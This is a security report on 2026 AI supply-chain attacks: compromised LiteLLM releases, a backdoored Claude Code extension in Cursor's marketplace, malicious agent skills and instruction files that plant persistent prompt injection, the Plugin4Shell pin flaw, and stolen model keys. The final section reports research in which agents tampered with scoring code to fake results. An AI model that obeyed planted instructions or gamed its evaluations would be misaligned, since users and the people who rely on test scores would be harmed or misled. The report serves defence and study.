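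PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Many users never chose it, because it came with another package they installed. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly. An advisory from the security company Integrity360, *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), names several of them, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands; DSPy, a library for building programs around language models; and MLflow, a tool for tracking and evaluating models.

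### From a security scanner to the publishing credential

The attack probably began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a hacking group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious release of Trivy on 19 March. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, so projects that asked for an older version could get malicious code. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy through npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and Checkmarx to LiteLLM. The campaign reached telnyx, a Python library for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM.

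LiteLLM ran Trivy in an automated job that tested its code for security problems. Boost Security found that this job had access to more than 230 secrets. Some entries on the published list are ordinary settings, such as a retry limit, rather than credentials. The list also includes credentials for publishing on PyPI, passwords for production databases, keys to cloud accounts and to dozens of model providers, and a key to Braintrust, an evaluation service that had its own breach in May. Trivy needed few of these, if any, to scan the code.

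The sources differ on how certain this route is. PyPI states as fact that a compromised Trivy exposed the publishing token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack started there. Boost Security calls it a working hypothesis, because every run of the job it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed the last clean version of Trivy. LiteLLM also didn't use the GitHub component with the altered labels.

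The remaining possibilities are that a developer or another job downloaded the malicious release directly or ran Trivy's container image. The Trivy compromise is still the best explanation, given the timing, the same group's involvement and PyPI's later statement, made after it worked with LiteLLM's maintainers. But nobody has published evidence showing which machine the token leaked from.

The attackers uploaded both versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release pipeline, as attackers had done on npm in the Nx and Cline compromises. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

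### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the gateway component and ran only when a program loaded that component, so a developer who used LiteLLM just to call models from a script was probably unaffected.

Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and removed that limitation. It added a `.pth` file, which Python processes automatically whenever it starts. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was therefore enough to trigger the malicious code, even if no program ever used LiteLLM.

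FutureSearch says the malware ran during installation. Boost Security says, more carefully, that it ran in every Python process that started afterwards. A developer's machine or build server starts Python constantly, so the difference hardly matters in practice, except that a check limited to install scripts could have missed the attack.

Both versions searched for server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command history and environment variables, which often hold model keys. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to servers whose addresses resembled those of LiteLLM and Checkmarx. It also tried to install a program that would survive a restart, and tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

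### A crash on one laptop

The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer without a mistake in its code. Its startup file launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and so on. At FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, this produced about 11,000 processes and froze an engineer's laptop.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes the engineer's conversation with Claude Code during the investigation. The malicious package arrived when Cursor started an add-on that FutureSearch had written. The add-on depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version, so it fetched the malicious release six minutes after the upload. The project the engineer was working on was safe because it specified an older version.

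Claude at first wrongly said the strange commands were "not malware" and blamed a runaway Claude Code session, and later a Cursor update. The engineer kept asking, and 27 minutes after the investigation began, Claude found the file and identified it as malware. It then confirmed in an isolated container that PyPI was still serving the package, and drafted the public warning. The engineer says AI tools let someone without security training do this quickly, but that it took scepticism to make Claude look for malice.

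The attackers tried to suppress another warning, a report of the malware that a researcher had posted on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. About an hour later, somebody using a maintainer's account closed the report without explanation. Boost Security counted 334 comments on it, 293 of them stock phrases such as thanks for a helpful tip. Most of the accounts that posted these phrases appeared to belong to real developers, and Boost Security suspects the attackers had stolen their logins earlier.

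The attackers then used the same maintainer's account to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some held production deployments for LiteLLM's business customers. The Nx attackers had used stolen GitHub tokens in much the same way, but here the damage came within hours rather than days.

### How long the packages were available

Published exposure times range from 40 minutes to more than six hours.

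| Exposure time | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | LiteLLM | First upload to quarantine |
| 46 minutes | FutureSearch | First upload to quarantine |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI | Upload to quarantine |
| 5 hours 21 minutes | LiteLLM | Period in which it considers users at risk |
| More than 6 hours | Google, on its Agent Development Kit | Period in which an installation could be affected |

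Quarantine stops people downloading a package, and deletion comes later. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the company and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC, which explains the longer of its two figures.

The two shortest figures can't be right for version 1.82.8. FutureSearch's article puts the quarantine at 11:25, but its engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figure fits this evidence much better. PyPI gives 1 hour 19 minutes between upload and the first report. If PyPI measured from the first upload, the report came at 11:58, the same minute FutureSearch emailed PyPI. On the same assumption, the quarantine came at about 13:11, after the attackers had closed the warning on GitHub.

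eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* is the public source for Google's figure. It also reports 40 minutes and does not reconcile the two. Assuming a longer window is a sensible precaution, because stored copies of the package can remain after the registry removes its own. The FutureSearch engineer, for example, triggered the malware again later that day just by reopening Cursor.

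Two and a half hours is the best figure for how long the public could download the malware. A company checking its own machines should use the longer windows and also look for stored copies.

### Why downloads do not count victims

FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, or roughly 1,020 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period, a compatible rate of roughly 780 a minute.

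PyPI also compared the count of 119,000 with normal traffic. LiteLLM usually has about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in that time, so the count is about 46% of normal. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations took whatever version was latest. FutureSearch reports that 88% of the packages depending on LiteLLM allowed a malicious version, but this counts packages rather than installations. A lock file, which records the exact versions to install, could still have protected a developer using one of those packages.

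Neither download count measures how many people lost credentials. A build server may reinstall everything for each job, so one busy company can account for hundreds of downloads. Scanners and mirrors also inflate the count, as they probably did in the Cline case. In FutureSearch's data, 14,532 downloads, or 31%, were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing until a program loaded the gateway. FutureSearch still treats each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through Python's standard installer as a separate infected environment, which is too strong a claim.

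Download counts can also understate how many machines received the package. An organisation with a package proxy may download a file once and pass it to hundreds of machines. A developer may build the package into a container image that other people run. LiteLLM's own container image was safe in March because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*, citing the security company CloudSEK, reports 153 GB of leaked credentials, with more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated pipelines potentially affected. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's download count. Stored copies of the package could explain part of the gap, or the figure may measure something other than the number of machines that installed LiteLLM.

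Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*, which reposts a BleepingComputer article, says the hackers, TeamPCP, claimed to have stolen data from hundreds of thousands of devices. Thieves have reasons to exaggerate, such as getting a higher price for the data they sell. Thousands of organisations could well have been affected, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

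Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, was among the companies breached. A breach at such a supplier can expose its customers' material even if those customers never installed LiteLLM. Hackers' claims about what they took from a company are weaker evidence than what the company confirms, just as TeamPCP's device count is weaker evidence than PyPI's logs.

### The TanStack compromise, May 2026

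In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of open-source libraries that many web developers use, and the compromise reached two OpenAI employees' devices. TanStack is general programming software, so an AI company can be exposed through the same packages as any other software company.

On 11 May, researchers at Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them a library from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM lets its users call Mistral's models, but it avoided the attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that library.

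### The leaked master key, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. This time the compromise was traced to LiteLLM's own master key for its installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running coding agents.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026), reconstructs what happened. On 27 May, somebody at the company put a configuration file containing the master key in a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

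The platform held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, although one with narrow permissions would have been enough. The attacker copied it and gained control of every repository. The token also bypassed GitHub's second login check for sensitive actions. The attacker then ran workflows that collected more credentials, including two engineers' tokens.

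Eleven days later the attacker tried to get approval for a change that would make the release pipeline take its code from a malicious repository. This failed because few people could approve changes to the pipeline. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off this protection and make the change.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, however, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Requiring the office device might not have stopped the attack because, as Wang points out, the owner's token could have removed that requirement.

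| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| What let the attacker in | A PyPI credential, probably exposed through Trivy | LiteLLM's own unrevoked master key |
| How the malware reached PyPI | Direct upload | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
| LiteLLM's official container images | Safe | Affected |
| Time until PyPI's quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

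*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the October upload at 11:40 UTC and the quarantine at 13:23. The container images stayed up almost an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

After the March attack, FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented it. This is plausible, because the attackers used a stored credential from outside the pipeline. PyPI says LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards, but that did not stop the October attack, in which LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. If a user had checked whether the release came from the right pipeline, the check would have passed.

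*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin attributes this to Wiz, which is also the source of the download figure. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. Wang noticed that inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to model providers.

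By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release. The attacker is unidentified. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but nobody has publicly tied the group to the October attack.

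## Persistent backdoors: the Cursor marketplace extension and the files agents reload

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace for code editor extensions. They were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 developers may have received one. Unlike the malware in the Nx and LiteLLM compromises, which mainly targeted credentials, this malware tried to install a persistent backdoor. Such a backdoor is a hidden means of access that survives restarts, updates or removal of the program that installed it.

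### What the altered extension did

The extension adds Claude Code to a code editor. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attacker used the extension's Anthropic identifier, so developers who looked up Claude Code in Cursor found the malicious copy under the right name. Those who already had the extension could receive the malware as an update. Outside researchers found the malicious code at the start of the extension's main file, ahead of Anthropic's code.

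According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code first collected details about the machine, including its user, operating system, working folders and IP address. It also took the names of environment variables, but not their values. Those names could have shown the attacker which machines were worth returning to.

The code then tried to give the attacker a way back into the machine. It added the attacker's key to those the machine accepts for SSH, a standard method of remote login, and tried to turn SSH on. It also tried to open a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to log in. Separate scripts retried the connection about once a minute and were meant to restart after a reboot.

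Remote login failed on most machines, partly because of errors in the malicious code and partly because switching on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Cursor's notice is inconsistent about which steps failed. In one passage, Cursor says that adding the key, switching on SSH and opening the connection would nearly always fail together, but in another it says that the extension still added the key. The second is probably right, because Cursor's test for an affected machine is to look for that key. If so, developers who had already switched on SSH may have been at greater risk, a case the notice doesn't address.

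Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. A later Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, updated on 30 October, adds version 2.1.312 and specifies the Windows and macOS copies. It also corrects the file fingerprints, which are codes that identify an exact file. It assigns the first notice's Windows fingerprint to 2.1.312 and omits the macOS one. A company that searched only for the original fingerprints could therefore have missed both listed copies of 2.1.313.

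The 5,000 figure is an upper limit. It counts users who requested the affected versions from Cursor's cache that day, whether or not anyone found the backdoor on their machines.

### From a supplier's key to the marketplace

The attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how the attacker used one credential to find the next.

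| Credential | Where the attacker got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Fireworks | Storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks |
| Credentials left in records of coding-agent sessions | The shared storage | Some of the online services that Cursor used |
| A credential in Cursor's internal data | Cursor's internal data | The cache that supplied the extension marketplace |

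The shared storage was read-only, so the attacker could copy the data but not change it. This gave little protection because the data contained credentials that granted other access. The data consisted of session records, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was permitted to use for training models. A session record can include anything the agent read or printed during a task, so a key in a settings file can easily end up in one.

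Cursor says that the records contained API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers and covered fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. But a few working credentials were enough for the attacker to continue. The online services held archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

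It is unclear when the attacker obtained Cursor's Fireworks key, because Cursor does not say which of two intrusions at Fireworks exposed it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and that the second began on 23 October at a cloud provider hosting the company's research machines. The intruders reached Fireworks' own development machines the next day. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, adds that the first intrusion reached keys stored for a small number of customers' evaluation jobs. The attacker had about five days to get from Fireworks to the marketplace if the second intrusion exposed the key, and at least three weeks if the first did.

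Cursor may also have missed a chance to stop the attack. In its numbered account, Cursor lists its discovery of the intrusion before the attack on the marketplace. It then deactivated the Fireworks key and began replacing other credentials. If the list is in chronological order, at least one stolen credential still worked on 29 October, while Cursor was replacing them. In the Cline compromise and the October attack on LiteLLM, attackers also used exposed credentials that the companies had failed to revoke. Cursor's task was probably harder, because it first had to work out which credentials the attacker had seen.

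Fireworks attributes its own breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group and links it to a wider series of thefts of access to AI models. According to Greig, Google's investigators have seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. Developers' machines often hold keys to models, so a backdoor on them would be useful to these thieves. But Cursor has not named its attacker, and some of these groups pass their access to others, so the person who altered the extension may not be the one who broke into Fireworks.

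Cursor builds and distributes its editor from a separate code-hosting system, which it says the attacker never accessed. No release-signing keys leaked either. Control of the editor's official updates would have let the attacker reach many more people than one extension did. The last attacker activity Cursor saw was on 1 November, and the company blocked it.

### What the safety of the official copies meant

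Microsoft said that the malicious packages never appeared on its Visual Studio Marketplace and that Claude Code's npm package was unaffected. Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been compromised. Cursor says that Open VSX, the public store that supplies its marketplace's extensions, never hosted the malware.

These statements were useful to people who had installed Claude Code from one of those places, but they did not protect people who got it through Cursor, whose marketplace supplied the altered files from its own cache. Anyone who checked the copy on Open VSX would have found nothing wrong with it. A more cautious model would not have helped either, because the malicious code did not depend on Claude doing anything.

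The malware's location may also have delayed its discovery. In the Nx, Cline and LiteLLM compromises, attackers published malicious versions on public registries, where outside companies watch for suspicious releases. The altered Claude Code extension existed only in Cursor's cache, and it stayed available longer than the malicious packages in any of those attacks. To detect it, an outsider would have had to compare the file Cursor supplied with the original. Cursor has since checked that every other extension in the marketplace was authentic.

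### Why coding agents offer more places to hide

The malware in the Cursor incident used ordinary features of Windows and macOS to stay in place. A coding agent gives attackers more places to hide a backdoor, because it reloads instruction files, skills, plugins and start-up settings at the start of each session. An instruction planted in any of these can therefore take effect in each new session without a malicious program running in between.

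Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that a skill can direct the agent to fetch more instructions from a web address. The harmful instructions then need not be on the developer's machine until the agent fetches them.

Malicious text planted in skills or instruction files is hard to tell apart from legitimate instructions. Developers often keep these files in a shared repository so everyone's agent follows the same rules. A planted line can therefore reach the whole team, and a developer who deletes it locally may get it back with the next update. Laboratory tests with rule files had already shown that a few added sentences can change which packages an agent installs.

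An agent may also be able to edit the files it later takes instructions from. A single successful prompt injection could then affect sessions that don't contain the original malicious text, as in the Codex workflow that a researcher attacked for Black Hat.

Planted text also has disadvantages for an attacker. It does nothing unless somebody starts the agent, and the model may ignore it or refuse to follow it. Attackers can reduce this uncertainty by using the text, or code supplied with it, to install a conventional backdoor.

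### Skills that turn malicious later

A skill may change after someone reviews it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (7 August 2026) describes research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who exploited this. They cloned existing skills and later added credential-stealing code to the clones. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

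This was a real attack, but the download count does not show how many people it harmed. As in the LiteLLM case, one user can account for many downloads. Some downloads may also have come before the attackers added the malicious code, though those users could have received it in a later update. The family's popularity still gave the attackers many potential victims before they revealed what the skills were for.

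In June 2026, AIR, a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, demonstrated a variation that leaves the skill unchanged. It built a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web page for part of their instructions, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. Once the skill had passed the checks, AIR changed the page's content. Scanners could not have found the new instructions by reading the skill file, because the instructions were on the web page.

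*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) calls the skill harmless and says it reportedly reached 26,000 agents. AIR's later article, *Plugin4Shell*, calls the skill malicious and claims that AIR "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents. The number comes from AIR. Reaching an agent may give an attacker the chance to control it, but it doesn't mean the attacker did. Hoppe examines the public traces on GitHub, including the proposal to add the skill and the review that followed, and separates what they confirm from what only AIR reports.

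AIR also describes the hijacking, through their repositories, of 925 skills that people already used. It calls this SkillJacking and says it affected 134,000 agents. The original author of a hijacked skill may have done nothing wrong, so a user who checked the author's reputation would have learned little about who now controlled the code.

Someone can even gain influence over a skill by accident. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found placeholder web addresses in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The addresses led to scam pages, which the researchers observed on macOS.

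The scams were real, but this case is evidence of a weakness, not a persistent backdoor. A scam page aimed at people may have no effect on an agent that opens it, but the owner of the address could replace the scam with text written for agents without changing any of the 349 skills.

### Fake copies of popular skills

The campaign that AIR calls TrojanPony used skills to deliver ordinary Windows malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who had published lookalikes of popular skills since July. The lookalikes included a genuine, signed program that loaded the attacker's code and installed a trojan called MopsStealer. Depending on the version, the program did this when the user installed the skill or when the agent used it.

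The original account had disappeared by 26 November, but AIR still found the malware in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 (85%) were forks, which are users' copies of other people's repositories. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to another 20, which belonged to real developers. People who trusted those developers would have had no obvious reason to suspect the files.

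The number of repositories is a poor measure of the number of victims, because many people fork a project without running it, while one popular repository can infect many computers. The count is better evidence of how hard the malware was to remove, since taking down the attacker's account left hundreds of copies under other names.

Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one copy of a malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh, a directory of skills, after passing three security scans. Those results may have helped the campaign by making the skill look safe. This case does not show how well the scans work on average, but a malicious skill can evidently pass three of them.

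### Plugin4Shell: a version lock that agents did not check

Pinning is one defence against add-ons that change after review. A marketplace records the 40-character code of the version that somebody reviewed, and the agent is meant to install only that version. If the author or an intruder later adds malicious code, users of the pinned version should not receive it.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in this defence that it called Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, which all requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit the way Git, the program that tracks versions of code, looks up names. The agent would then install different code and still report that it had installed the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remedy as a single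 check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the malicious code can arrive without any action by the victim. The attacker still has to control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), this could happen if the plugin's author turned malicious, somebody stole a maintainer's account, or the repository changed hands. The attack is therefore less universal than "zero-click" suggests, but AIR's account of SkillJacking indicates that these conditions do arise.

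The flaw was especially awkward for organisations that had deliberately pinned their installations as a precaution, because GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository. The marketplace could not fully solve the problem either, since the missing check was in the agent.

The vendors responded differently after AIR told them in June.

| Agent | Response by late September |
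|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google was retiring the product |

Anthropic did not mention the fix in its release notes. Keeping quiet can protect users who have not yet updated, because it gives attackers less to work from. But companies that read the notes to decide whether the update was urgent saw only items such as connection problems and scrolling. By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that many companies use to track needed repairs.

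AIR presented Plugin4Shell as a flaw it had discovered, not an attack it had seen criminals use. The "millions of agents affected" in its headline is best read as the number exposed. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although its own SkillJacking research had already shown the danger of hijacked add-ons. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject and says customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. Still, the fixes in Claude Code and Codex support its central finding.

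### How long access lasted and what removal achieved

An attacker can have access to a victim's machine for much longer than the malicious file is available to download. A developer could install the altered Claude Code extension in a minute and keep the backdoor for months. The last column below shows what removing the add-on would probably do, based on how each case worked.

| Case | Attack or demonstration | Known dates | Would removing the add-on be enough? |
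|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Claude Code extension | Attack | Available for about 11 hours on 29 October | No. The login key and scripts stay behind |
| TrojanPony skills | Attack | July to at least 26 November | Probably not. The trojan is a separate program |
| Cloned skills found by Zenity | Attack | Reported on 7 August | It would not recover credentials already stolen |
| AIR's test skill | Demonstration | From June, and still live on 23 September according to Hoppe | It would stop the agent fetching new instructions through the skill |
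| Plugin4Shell | Demonstration of a flaw | Found in May, published on 17 September | It would not undo anything a substituted plugin had already done |

Cursor and the hosting company took down the attacker's server, which cut the connection the backdoor relied on. This quickly protected everyone affected, including people who had not heard of the incident, but it did not clean their machines. Rojas cites advice from the security company Sophos that uninstalling the extension leaves the backdoor in place. Cursor published scripts that remove the attacker's login key, the start-up entries and any running connections, and it advises victims to consider rebuilding the machine.

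Cursor also tells victims to replace their credentials from a different, trusted machine. If the backdoor still works on the original machine, the attacker might be able to copy new credentials entered there too. The extension collected only limited information at first, but that does not rule out later theft through the backdoor.

OpenClaw, which came with the unauthorised Cline release, raised a similar problem. In both cases, developers had to find software they had never knowingly installed.

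If a malicious instruction has installed nothing else, deleting every copy of it may be enough. A developer who deletes it only from their own machine can get it again from the team's repository, and a colleague's agent may still be following it. Updating the agent doesn't remove the instruction, because the new version will normally load the same files. A company therefore needs to check the shared source of those files and any changes the agent made while following the instruction.

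## The Braintrust breach of May 2026: model keys held by an evaluation service

The attack on Cursor began with a key held by one of its suppliers. Evaluation services hold such keys for many customers. In May 2026, Braintrust, which makes software for testing and monitoring AI products, found that someone had broken into one of its cloud accounts. It advised all its customers to replace the model keys they had stored with it.

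### Why an evaluation service needs its customers' keys

An evaluation harness such as Inspect usually runs on the tester's own machines, while a hosted service does a similar job on the supplier's. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its support assistant follows the refund policy. The service can send test questions to the model behind the assistant and have a second model grade the answers. It can also grade the assistant's answers to real shoppers.

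The service makes these requests with an API key from the shop's own account with the model provider, so the shop pays for them. It needs a working copy of the key because tests often run when nobody is there to type it in. The settings page may show the key only as dots, but the service can still use it. Braintrust's warning concerned keys that customers had set up for a whole organisation, so one stolen key could affect everyone who relied on it.

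### What Braintrust confirmed

Braintrust discovered the intrusion on 4 May, after a report of suspicious behaviour. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the attackers had entered one of the company's Amazon Web Services cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' model keys. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own internal credentials and brought in outside specialists. On 5 May it emailed the administrators of organisations that had stored keys, with signs of intrusion to look for and steps to take.

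To complete the clean-up, each customer had to create a new key with the model provider, enter it in Braintrust and revoke the old one. Deleting the old key from Braintrust's settings page would not stop a thief from using a copy, because the provider would still accept it.

Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, quotes the company's notice. In the first week, Braintrust had confirmed that the incident affected one customer and was investigating reports from three more of suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. It had found no wider exposure. These figures may be too low, because a customer whose usage already varies a lot could easily miss a thief's additional usage.

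TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", which is hard to reconcile with a notice confirming unauthorised access and an affected customer. By contrast, Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the damage extended to "every downstream customer's AI stack". He named Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe among the companies that had probably stored keys with Braintrust. Blasco was speaking as an outsider, and the notice did not confirm that thieves had used any of those companies' keys.

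Braintrust said the cause was under investigation. An unsigned article, *Braintrust Cybersecurity Incident*, attributes the breach to a misconfigured storage area and cites a report to customers that it neither links to nor quotes. It also says that routine monitoring detected the intrusion, which contradicts the company's notice. A misconfigured storage area is a possible cause, but so are a stolen employee login and a flaw in Braintrust's software.

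The LiteLLM compromise six weeks earlier had exposed a customer's key to Braintrust. This is weak evidence that the two incidents are connected, because such a key would not normally give access to Braintrust's own cloud account.

### What a stolen model key is worth

The clearest estimate of what a stolen key is worth comes from the evaluator METR. In March 2026, a thief took one of its keys and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) values the computing the thief used at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. Google's investigators have seen thieves run up more than three times that daily amount on other victims' accounts.

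The key was on a researcher's personal cloud machine, where coding agents were running behind a login page. The login check failed without warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the agents. The thief asked an agent for the key and also set up a way to return to the machine. METR suspects that the thief was looking for any hastily built AI app, so the theft may have had nothing to do with METR's work as an evaluator.

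METR's own testing helped hide the theft. Its tests use a great deal of computing and often produce strange errors, so a surge in usage did not look alarming. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key. The $600,000 is what a paying customer would have owed at list price. Stolen access may sell for much less, so the figure does not show what the thief earned.

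By November 2026 this kind of theft was called LLM-jacking, a term used in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026). Several companies that store other people's keys reported intrusions that autumn. *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) covers the breach of an online console for the coding agent OpenCode. *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) covers the breach of a hosting platform whose customers found someone using their keys. Another evaluation company, Comet, lost keys of its own, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026).

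| Where the keys were | Month in 2026 | What the attackers reached | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher's cloud machine | March | One key to public models | About $600,000 of computing |
| Braintrust | May | Probably customers' model keys | One customer affected, three more with suspicious spikes |
| OpenCode's console | October | Possibly users' model keys | 1.4% of users affected |
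| Comet | October | 29 of Comet's own model keys | No customer keys taken, according to Comet |
| Northflank | October | Possibly all the settings customers had stored, including keys | Customers reported unauthorised use |

Railway, a hosting company, disclosed a breach on 21 October. It believes the attack was one of a series targeting platforms for their AI keys (Heaton, 2026, *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*). The list of victims fits that explanation, but hosting platforms also store database passwords and other credentials, so a breach at one does not prove that the attackers wanted AI keys.

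Comet's case is the closest to Braintrust's. An intruder used a credential from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test areas, where a flaw in its evaluation platform, Opik, exposed the company's keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Comet learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity.

A company can avoid storing keys with a supplier by running an evaluation platform itself, but then it has to protect the keys. Brinsa points out that a standard installation of the free version of Opik has no login, and under Opik's security policy, operators should treat anyone who can reach the installation as an administrator. This may be reasonable on a closed network, but an installation open to the internet would be a poor replacement for a hosted service.

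Some keys are valuable for more than the computing they provide. METR treats keys to publicly available models as much less sensitive than keys that give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The key stolen in March was of the less sensitive kind. A criminal might pay extra for a model without safeguards, and a competitor might value the private reasoning, although METR has no evidence that anyone obtained either.

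An ordinary model key may not let its holder see the customer's past prompts, but other credentials can. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes a coding agent that put a credential in a public repository. An outsider used it to download samples of prompts sent to three models, then tested secrets found in the samples. Evaluation services hold similar data, including test questions and answers from customers' products, though Braintrust's warning mentioned keys and not this data.

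### Scores as a second target

An attacker may also want to change the scores that a harness produces. Houlamy and colleagues found that most common frameworks rely on results from an environment that the agent's code controls. Some also leave the answers where that code can access them, so a harness can report success on a task the agent hasn't solved.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) presents an automated tool that audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws. The tool obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks.

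These are worst-case results, because the researchers built the tool to find the largest false score it could. They show how vulnerable some benchmarks are to determined cheating, not how often models cheat in ordinary tests. The researchers also used the tool to repair four of the better-designed benchmarks, which reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Since the same tool searched for the flaws and checked the repairs, a different attacker might still find flaws it missed.

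In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve small machine-learning programs. They didn't tell the agents to cheat, but they left the scoring code open to changes. The agents tampered with it in half of the runs. When the researchers calculated the score from a protected copy instead, no attempt succeeded, but the typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

The tampering rate of one half was the same for both models tested, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never. The models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were also far weaker than those that companies now test, so the rate is weak evidence about current products.

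The researchers also ran scripted attacks that tried to change the score and to read the hidden answers. Protecting the scoring code and hiding the answers each left the other weakness open, so a tester who fixes only one can still publish a false result. With both protections in place, all 240 scripted attacks failed.

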